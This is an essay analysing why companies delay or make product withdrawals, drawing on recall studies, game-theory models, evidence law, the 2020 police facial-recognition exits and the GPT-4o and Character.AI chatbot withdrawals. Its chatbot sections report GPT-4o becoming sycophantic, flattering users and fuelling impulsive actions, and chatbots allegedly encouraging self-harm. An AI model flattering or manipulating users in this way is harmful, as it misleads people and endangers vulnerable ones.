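The drug companies' losses were about twelve times the direct costs of the recalls, such as destroying stock. Jarrell and Peltzman attributed much of the difference to lost goodwill, since neither lawsuits nor lost sales of the recalled product seemed large enough to explain it. They had expected competitors to gain and were surprised to find that competitors lost too.

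Recalls that ended in the drug's withdrawal were followed by an average fall of 12.2%, compared with 6.4% for other recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Companies presumably withdrew the more dangerous products, so this doesn't prove that withdrawing doubled the loss. There were also only five withdrawals, including Tylenol.

Later researchers disputed the figures for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the recalls and found little sign of the large losses that Jarrell and Peltzman had reported. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no statistically significant average effect across 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016. The Firestone study found large initial losses for Ford and Bridgestone, which owned Firestone, but both companies recovered their market value as investors learned more about the actual costs.

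In a car recall, the owner usually gets a free repair and keeps the car, so it resembles a rollback or a fix to an AI system more than a withdrawal. The drug recalls are closer to a withdrawal, at least where the product never came back. The small or absent effects for cars suggest that investors may not punish a company much for repairing a product. The evidence that they punish a withdrawal is weaker than it first seems, because it comes from a few very dangerous products.

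Going first may carry a penalty. *Hiding in the Herd* examines 3,117 US car recalls over 48 years and finds that 73% came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with seven or eight recalls following the first. The share price of the company that recalled first fell up to 67% more than those of the companies that followed. If a follower lost 1% of its value, the leader could lose as much as 1.67%.

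In August 2017, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel-tank valves, and within days Honda announced a fuel-tank recall and Chrysler an oil-hose recall, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. The researchers take such clusters as a sign that companies time their announcements to follow a competitor's. Shared suppliers or a burst of regulatory activity could also cause some of these clusters, but they would less easily explain why the first company to announce a recall takes a larger stock penalty.

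A carmaker that delays a recall is waiting for another firm to attract the headlines, whereas a firm in a war of attrition is waiting to take over its rival's market. Once another carmaker has drawn the attention, the one that waited acts quickly. The penalty for going first also grows with the time since the last cluster of recalls. This is discouraging for AI companies, because withdrawals of AI systems are rare and the first one after a long gap would stand out.

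### Being wrong in company

Managers may also follow one another to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein consider managers who want to seem capable, whether or not their decisions make money. In their model, capable managers tend to receive the same information and the others receive only noise, so a manager who disagrees with everyone else looks less capable.

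A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Two managers must each decide whether a product is safe enough to keep on the market. Each has a 50% chance of being capable. Capable managers all receive the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the evidence other managers receive is right half the time. If observers assume that each manager acts on their own evidence, then once the truth comes out, observers should assign these probabilities that a manager is capable.

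| | The other manager agreed | The other manager disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager was right** | 65% | 53% |
| **The manager was wrong** | 46% | 13% |

A manager who makes the same mistake as a rival looks almost average, since capable people sometimes make it too, but a manager who is wrong alone ruins their reputation. Managers also get less credit for being right alone than for being right along with a rival, because observers suspect luck.

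Suppose the first manager has kept the product and the second has evidence that it is unsafe. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second manager thinks the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Keeping it gives an average reputation of about 56%, while withdrawing it gives 33%. The second manager therefore keeps the product, and the evidence of danger never influences anyone else.

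The result depends on the assumption that capable managers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, agreement would be a weaker sign of ability, and managers would have less reason to imitate one another. The assumption is reasonable for AI companies, which share many sources of information, such as published safety tests and staff who move between them. But herding should weaken as evidence improves, because a manager who is nearly certain that a product is dangerous can expect to be proved right. Merck had evidence from a placebo-controlled trial when it withdrew Vioxx on its own.

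### A reputation for never giving in

A company may also refuse to withdraw one product so that future opponents will think it never gives in. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, analyses this motive using a chain store that competitors challenge in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than it saves in that town, so the store would never fight the last competitor. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store always fights, even a store that doesn't always fight may profit from fighting the early ones to scare off the rest.

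An AI company might have several products, each facing a different rival that must decide whether to try to outlast it. If each rival would gain as much from the company giving in as it would lose from the company resisting, it will try only if it thinks resistance is less than 50% likely. The last rival will therefore stay away only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the company is stubborn by nature.

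With two rivals left, a one in four chance is enough. An ordinary company resists the first of them one time in three, which brings the total chance of resistance to one-half. A rival that sees the company resist then raises the chance that it is stubborn from one-quarter to one-half, which is just enough to deter the last rival. The chance needed halves again with each extra rival, so with seven left, even a 1% chance of stubbornness will keep the next one away. (This works only if being left alone is worth more to the company than one act of resistance costs.)

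By this reasoning, a company with many other products to defend has a stronger motive to keep an unsafe one on the market. This conflicts with the earlier finding that firms with several plants close one more readily. The motive is probably weaker when the reason for withdrawing is specific and easy to check. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a decisive trial, so others had little reason to expect it to give up a drug with a clean record.

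In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul model a negotiation in which each side might be a type that never lowers its demand. Ordinary negotiators imitate that type, so the negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which the side with the weaker reputation for stubbornness may give in at the start.

A small difference in reputation can outweigh a large difference in costs. Suppose firms A and B have the same prize and the same costs, but people think there is a 5% chance that A will never withdraw and only a 1% chance that B never will. B then withdraws immediately with a probability of 80%. If it doesn't, people raise their estimate of the chance that B will never withdraw to 5%, and the two firms continue on equal terms. A would lose its initial advantage only if its monthly losses were at least 54% or so higher than B's.

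A reputation for stubbornness can be dangerous when both firms have one, because if neither ever withdraws, both unsafe systems will keep running. Believing that a rival will never withdraw can also make restraint seem pointless, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A company can withdraw an unsafe product without looking weak in court, as Merck did with Vioxx. After the withdrawal, Merck announced that it would fight the lawsuits one at a time, and it won most of those that reached a verdict. It didn't offer a general settlement until 2007, and the amount was much less than many analysts had predicted.

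### Whether a court can treat withdrawal as an admission

US law gives companies some protection when they withdraw a product after someone has been hurt. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of a later safety measure when it is offered to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise avoid making their products safer, and partly because a company can have good reasons to improve a product that was not at fault.

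If a chatbot harms someone in May and the company withdraws it in June, the injured person generally can't use the withdrawal to prove that the chatbot was defective. So in most federal cases, a lawyer would be giving poor advice by telling the company to keep the chatbot running to avoid admitting fault. Keeping it running could also injure more people, who could then argue that the company already knew of the danger.

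A court may still allow the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness. It may also allow the evidence to prove that the company controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes the point. For example, if an engineer testifies that the company couldn't have run the service without a certain function, the injured person's lawyer may be able to show that the company removed that function a week later.

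The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If a company withdraws a chatbot from children in March and it harms an adult in May, the adult may be able to use the withdrawal as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A partial withdrawal therefore gives less protection against later claims than a complete one, at least if the remaining users face the same risk.

Some federal courts also don't apply the rule to measures that a regulator has ordered, since a company needs no encouragement to do what it must. This gives a company a reason to act before the order arrives. State courts have their own rules, and California's doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which the injured person need not prove carelessness.

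A withdrawal also alerts injured people that they may have a claim, as it did for thousands of Vioxx users in 2004, and no rule of evidence can prevent that. Many courts will also admit the internal study that led to a withdrawal, because a study alone doesn't make anything safer. But lawyers can usually obtain that study whether or not the company withdraws the product.

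## Facial recognition for police, June 2020: three withdrawals in four days

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition. Police mostly use this software to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of arrest photographs, and a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. For more than two years, researchers had been publishing evidence that commercial face software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The companies had responded by improving their products or disputing the evidence.

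### Evidence that didn't lead to withdrawal

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs were wrong for 6% to 12% of all faces. They were wrong for 21% to 35% of women with darker skin, but for less than 1% of men with lighter skin.

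All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small facial recognition firm. The table gives the gap between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
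|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors together pressured each of them to respond. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance, so we can't tell from the comparison how much difference the naming made. But rivalry plausibly speeds up repairs even where it delays withdrawals, since a company that repairs its product keeps its customers.

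Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, disputed the results in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service. Amazon's own test on 12,000 images had found no significant difference between ethnic groups. Wood also pointed out that guessing someone's gender and matching their identity are separate functions.

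That last objection is fair, because a program can misjudge a woman's gender and still match her photograph correctly. But in December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of 189 identity-matching algorithms, many of which produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The test did not include Rekognition, which Wood had said couldn't be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

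The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already tested Rekognition by comparing photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The test cost $12.33, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, or about one in 19. These errors came from more than 13 million comparisons, which shows that a program that is very rarely wrong about a single pair of faces can still produce many false matches when police search a large database.

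People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. The software therefore wrongly matched about one in ten of them, compared with one in 25 other members, although 28 errors is a small sample.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each match a confidence score and by default reported those scoring 80% or more. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) said this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs", but police should use at least 95%. Wood then recommended 99%, and reported that the false matches disappeared when Amazon reran the test with a larger set of photos.

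ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites a guide that Amazon published in 2017 with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The guide set the confidence threshold at 85%. Amazon recommended 99% but didn't require it, so the product was as safe as Amazon claimed only if police chose to follow that advice.

By July 2018, according to Snow, Amazon employees, shareholders, nearly 70 civil rights groups and more than 150,000 members of the public had asked the company to stop supplying facial recognition to governments. Amazon continued to supply it to the police for almost two more years.

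### What each company gave up

| Announcement | What stopped | Who lost it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Sales and updates of general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | New customers; existing clients kept support "as needed" | No end date |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of its facial recognition | Police, but not certain groups that trace missing children and trafficking victims | One year |
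| Microsoft, 11 June | Nothing already in use | Nobody; it promised not to sell to US police departments | Until Congress passed a national law |

Only Amazon withdrew a working product from police who already had it, and this was a temporary suspension. Microsoft's announcement wasn't a withdrawal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), the company's president, Brad Smith, said that it had no US police departments as customers for the software. He spoke only of police departments, and emails that the ACLU published a week later showed that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to a federal agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration.

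IBM went further than the others by ending sales of general purpose facial recognition to all customers, and *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reports that it would end its research too. But IBM's letter to Congress didn't define "general purpose", and DCD's *IBM stops selling general purpose facial recognition tools* raised the question of whether the company would still build custom systems.

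The three companies gave up very little money. IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2020). Amazon published no figure for police sales, but the Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County paid about $7 a month for its searches. At that price, a thousand police forces would bring in $84,000 a year. Microsoft had no revenue from police to lose. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company would withdraw an AI product it depended on.

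### What happened to the promises

In May 2021, Amazon extended its suspension "until further notice". Its terms of service have since described the suspension as covering only police departments' use of Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. Police may still use it to look for missing people. In January 2024, the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing its policy and pointed out that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces.

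The exceptions in Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* also left investigators an indirect route to the technology. Amazon named Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which both supply tools to investigators, among the organisations that could continue to use Rekognition. The US Government Accountability Office later listed both among the facial recognition services that federal law enforcement agencies had used between October 2019 and March 2022.

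IBM closed Watson Visual Recognition, the service that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, to new users in January 2021. IBM's *VisualRecognition* documentation gives 1 December 2021 as the date for deleting what remained. That was almost 18 months after the letter to Congress, and the closure covered image recognition of every kind, so it may have had other causes. In 2023, journalists revealed that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system, including facial recognition, for British police and immigration officials. The contract was worth far more than anything IBM is known to have given up in 2020. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system wasn't general-purpose.

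Microsoft made a real withdrawal in June 2022, two years after its promise, when it announced that its face software would stop guessing people's gender, age and emotions. Existing customers got a year to adapt. Microsoft had nearly eliminated the gap in its gender errors by the 2018 audit, but it withdrew the function because it was concerned that customers could use such guesses to stereotype people or deny them services. In 2024, it also barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. By the summer of 2025, Congress still hadn't passed the law that Smith had asked for, so the condition for ending Microsoft's original promise hadn't been met.

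### Who continued to supply the police

The three companies had never supplied most of the facial recognition that police used. Kashmir Hill called the announcements largely symbolic in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a New York Times article published two weeks later. She named the main suppliers as Vigilant Solutions, Cognitec, NEC, Rank One Computing and Clearview AI.

Hill's article was about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested in January 2020 for a theft he didn't commit. The police had relied on a false match from DataWorks Plus software that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One, so none of the June announcements would have prevented the arrest.

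Clearview, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, said it would carry on. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with it, and the US immigration enforcement agency signed a new contract with the company in September 2025. There is no good evidence that Clearview grew by taking customers from Amazon. It was already expanding, and it offered police a huge collection of photographs to search, which Rekognition didn't.

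Smith had warned of business stealing when he announced Microsoft's promise. He said the country wouldn't necessarily benefit if every responsible company left the market to those "not prepared to make a stand". Smith wanted Congress to act, so his warning served Microsoft's lobbying, but it also described the market accurately. The companies that left had so few police customers that their departure couldn't help the remaining suppliers much or protect many people.

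### Whether one exit caused the next

*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (2011), by the economists Pauli Murto and Juuso Välimäki, offers one explanation for exits that come close together. In their model, firms don't know whether it is worth staying in a market, and the answer is likely to be the same for all of them. Each firm learns from its own experience. Because it can also learn by watching who leaves, it stays longer than it would if it were alone.

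When a firm finally leaves, the others can infer that its experience was bad. Some may then leave at once, which gives the rest more reason to go. Murto and Välimäki call this an exit wave and show that these waves occur at random times.

A made-up example shows how quickly opinion can change. Suppose that every firm starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that selling facial recognition to police will cost more than it earns. Each then receives a private piece of evidence, such as a conversation with an important customer, which points the right way 70% of the time. IBM receives two pieces, and everyone knows this. A firm leaves once it thinks the chance of a loss is at least 75%. (The example ignores the benefit of waiting to see what others do.)

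| What a firm knows | Chance it gives to a loss |
|---|---|
| One bad piece of evidence | 61% |
| Two bad pieces, as at IBM | 78% |
| One bad piece, and IBM has left | 89% |
| One good piece, and IBM has left | 61% |
| One good piece, and both IBM and a second firm have left | 78% |

IBM leaves first, and a second firm with unfavorable evidence of its own follows immediately. The third firm has favorable evidence and would have stayed if only IBM had left, but the second exit persuades it to leave too. All three are gone within days, although nothing in the market has changed.

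The order of events in June 2020 fits this model well. Amazon acted two days after IBM. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called the move a reversal of Amazon's long defence of police use. Microsoft followed a day later, and City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police* quotes Smith saying it was "important to see what IBM has done".

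However, IBM's exit seems unlikely to have taught the others much. The research on errors had been public for years, and IBM had almost no revenue from facial recognition, so it was poorly placed to know whether selling it to the police would be profitable. IBM's customers had also known about the decision for some time. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that the company made its decision over several months and told them before it told the public. If Amazon and Microsoft had learned that the business was bad, they would probably also have left it for good, but Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year and Microsoft continued to sell its software to other customers.

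A simpler explanation is that the protests made selling to the police more damaging for every well-known company at the same time. On 27 May, two days after Floyd's murder, Amazon's shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. The proposals failed. Two weeks later, Amazon halted police use of the software, which it had refused to do since 2018, although no important new evidence about the software's errors had appeared in between.

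The protests can't have caused IBM's decision if the company had been working on it for months, but they probably influenced when and how IBM announced it. The protests began in late May, so they don't fully explain why all three announcements came in the second week of June. The timing may be partly due to a police reform bill that Democrats in Congress introduced on 8 June. IBM supported the bill's aims in its letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, and Amazon said in its statement two days later that Congress "appears ready" to regulate facial recognition.

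IBM's letter may also have put pressure on its rivals without telling them anything new about the product. Once IBM had taken a public position, journalists and employees could ask Amazon and Microsoft why they hadn't. In an exit wave, a firm's exit changes what its rivals believe about the market, but here it would have made staying harder for them to justify. A firm that has learned the business is bad should leave completely, whereas one that is worried about looking worse than IBM should announce only as much as it needs to satisfy its critics. Amazon's one-year pause and Microsoft's promise to continue not selling fit the second description better.

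Most likely, the protests made all three companies willing to say something, and IBM's letter and the bill determined the timing. A single episode can't rule out that Amazon also learned something from IBM's exit. But when several AI companies restrict similar products within days, it is worth checking how much the later ones gave up before concluding that they changed their minds about the danger.

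### Why some companies left and others stayed

The companies that withdrew sold many other products. Amazon's cloud division had sales of $35 billion in 2019. Even if police facial recognition brought in $1 million a year, a controversy that drove away 0.003% of the division's other sales would have cost Amazon as much. A diversified company can therefore have reason to withdraw a product to protect its other sales. This differs from the reason in the chemical industry, where a firm that closed one plant earned more from the plants it kept.

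Clearview had almost no sales to protect apart from those to police. SiliconANGLE reports that in May 2020 the company announced it would stop selling to private companies. That partial withdrawal made Clearview more dependent on police customers just before the protests began, and so less able to stop selling to them.

The number of products a company sells doesn't fully explain which companies withdrew, though. NEC, a large Japanese technology company with many lines of business, stayed in the police market. Kairos specialized in facial recognition, but its chief executive had announced in 2018 that it wouldn't sell to the police.

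| Company | Sells much besides facial recognition? | Depended on police and other government customers for it? | Position in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Suspended police use |
| NEC | Yes | Yes | Stayed |
| Kairos | No | No | Had already refused police work |
| Clearview | No | Yes | Stayed |

A company's dependence on government customers fits these four decisions better than its range of products does. NEC had spent decades selling fingerprint and face identification to governments, and those customers were unlikely to leave over its sales to police. Amazon sold to the general public and employed many engineers who objected to such sales. An AI company's willingness to withdraw a product may depend partly on whether its other customers dislike it, though four companies are too few to prove this.

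None of these companies seems to have been in a war of attrition, since there is no sign that any was losing money on police sales while waiting for a rival to leave. IBM left while the specialists stayed, and Microsoft had already turned down at least one police force, in California, so neither was waiting for anyone. Amazon does not seem to have faced a coordination problem, even though it stopped only after IBM did. IBM was hardly a competitor for police business, and Amazon's actual competitors, including Clearview and NEC, did not stop.

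Before June 2020, Amazon was in the unpaid-harm situation. Its software's errors cost it almost nothing, because people whom the police wrongly identified had little chance of making the supplier pay. The protests then made selling the software costly to the rest of Amazon's business. Companies that specialized in facial recognition remained in the unpaid-harm situation. Williams, for example, sued Detroit, not the software's supplier, over his arrest, and the city paid him $300,000 in 2024.

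The remedy for suppliers in this position is a rule that covers all of them or liability that reaches them. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, adopted such a rule in 2019 by banning their own police from using facial recognition. This excluded every supplier at once, so none could take over another's customers. Each ban applies only in the city that passed it.

Clearview's legal settlement shows a difficulty with the second remedy. Under an Illinois law, people can sue a company that collects data about their faces without consent. Clearview couldn't afford to pay the many people who had a claim, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. They will get little unless Clearview survives and grows, so the people who sued over the product now have a financial interest in keeping it on the market.

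## GPT-4o and Character.AI: two consumer chatbots, 2025–2026

The companies that limited police facial recognition in 2020 lost little revenue and few customers. In 2025 and 2026, two companies took chatbots away from people who talked to them every day, some of whom thought of them as friends. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. Both companies faced lawsuits over users' deaths, and both had large competitors.

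### A rollback within days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated its personality several times over the next year. The update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

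OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the trial preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success for ChatGPT's managers.

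The employees responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was wrong with the update. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

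Users complained within hours that ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This rollback was an easy decision because the most vocal users hated the update, the previous version was ready to use, and hardly anyone had had time to become attached to the new one. OpenAI would probably have lost more customers to rivals by keeping the update than by withdrawing it. The episode is therefore better evidence about why companies release unsafe products than about why they keep them available.

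OpenAI also gave up less than it seemed to. It went back to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had implicitly criticised too when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Customers compare chatbots on these skills, so competition may have influenced the choice, but nobody at OpenAI has given that reason on the record.

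### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

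Many users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

Users' attachment to a product makes it harder to withdraw. Cinemas and chemical plants rarely face this barrier to the same degree, and in a chatbot the attachment can be closely connected to the danger. A Wall Street Journal article in To Vima suggests that GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm both came from its tendency to mirror and encourage its users. Employees credited the model with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had trained updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, so unsurprisingly people liked the result.

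Research from late 2024 by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also suggests that the customers most likely to protest against a withdrawal include many who are vulnerable. The researchers analysed surveys of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

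OpenAI had seen this kind of attachment before, in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its technology and many people fell in love with the app's chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees argued that adults should be free to use such an app, while others considered it too risky. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI lost only one business customer when it parted with Replika, but by 2025 the attached users were its own subscribers.

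Only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again after August. Everyone else lost it for good, so for most users the withdrawal happened then. Restoring it only for subscribers is consistent with OpenAI protecting its revenue, since subscribers can cancel, but the company may also have wanted to avoid the cost of offering an old model to hundreds of millions of people for free. Giving people more time to adjust would not by itself explain the restriction, because free users needed that time too.

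### Six more months in service

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that spring, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, it faced five wrongful-death suits. The New York Times had also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

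GPT-4o remained available through the autumn. In a livestreamed question session in late October, where questions about the model outnumbered all others, Altman said it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He still promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being. Chief executives rarely say publicly that a product harms some customers and that the company will continue to sell it.

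That month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people who had access to the company's Slack. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

It is unlikely that OpenAI kept GPT-4o because of this target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that it did, and by January only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If all of them had left, the company would have lost users equal to only a fiftieth of the increase it wanted. The share may have been higher in October, but it would have had to be many times higher to matter much.

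Competitive pressure probably had more influence on the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and let users choose a personality such as "Friendly". These changes eventually made GPT-4o easier to withdraw, but they may also have brought back some of what made GPT-4o risky. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, more than were still using GPT-4o in January.

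### The retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for and hardly anyone still chose it. OpenAI did not mention harm in the announcement, but people briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason: OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

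These reasons are compatible, since a company loses less by acting on a safety concern once few customers are affected. But the 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. Most people couldn't choose it, because it was available only to users paying at least $20 a month, and those users had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The share among people who could choose it must have been higher, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

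The revenue at stake was small. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month. The real loss was probably much smaller, since fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week, and many GPT-4o users would have kept their subscriptions.

The announcement still caused great distress. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against it, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to recreate the model themselves. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Such accounts are as hard to verify as the claims that the model harmed people, but they mean that a company can't assume a sudden withdrawal is safe for everyone.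 A company might reasonably take some weeks to phase out a chatbot that people depend on, but that would not explain a six-month delay.

Lawyers suing OpenAI believe their lawsuits pushed it to act, and one of them, Jay Edelson, said it should have acted sooner. In early February, after the announcement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company. They concern users who died by suicide, attempted it or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. The lawsuits probably influenced the decision, because they made keeping the model more expensive, but neither OpenAI nor the people briefed on its reasons are reported to have said so.

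The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and that software developers could keep building on it after that. A developer could therefore still offer the public a companion chatbot based on GPT-4o.

### Character.AI and its users under 18

Users of Character.AI can talk to existing characters, such as celebrities or figures from video games, or create their own. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. Google hired several of its leaders in 2024 and licensed its technology, but Character.AI remained a separate business. It allowed users as young as 13 in the United States.

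In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him. The company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In another suit, two Texas families allege that a chatbot encouraged one child to harm himself and to be violent towards his parents.

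Over the following year, the company limited which characters minors could talk to, moved them to a separate, more cautious model and gave parents information about their children's use. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, said Character.AI had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of these changes, according to a TechCrunch interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

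On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit. They could still use its characters to make videos and stories. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimates that this affected about two million people, or 10% of its 20 million users. The true number of minors was probably higher, since children can lie about their age. The company introduced stronger age checks at the same time.

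Character.AI seems to have risked little immediate revenue. Sacra's *Character.AI* estimates that the company was earning $30 million a year in July 2025, mostly from subscriptions at $9.99 a month. Minors were about 10% of users, so if they brought in the same share of revenue, that was $3 million a year. Fewer teenagers than adults can pay for a subscription, so the real figure may be lower. But today's teenagers would have become adult customers, and the company told TIME that generations Z and Alpha were the core of its audience. Its daily users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes on the site.

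### Stated reasons and likely reasons

Character.AI's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It didn't mention the lawsuits, as Futurism noticed. Anand told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing and pointed to new research on the effects of chatbots, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy.

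A company in court has a reason to avoid linking a withdrawal to the claims against it, so this denial is weak evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over mental health crises and suicides, according to a headline in The American Bazaar. But the Garcia suit was already a year old when Character.AI acted, and if lawsuits alone had been enough, the company would probably have acted sooner.

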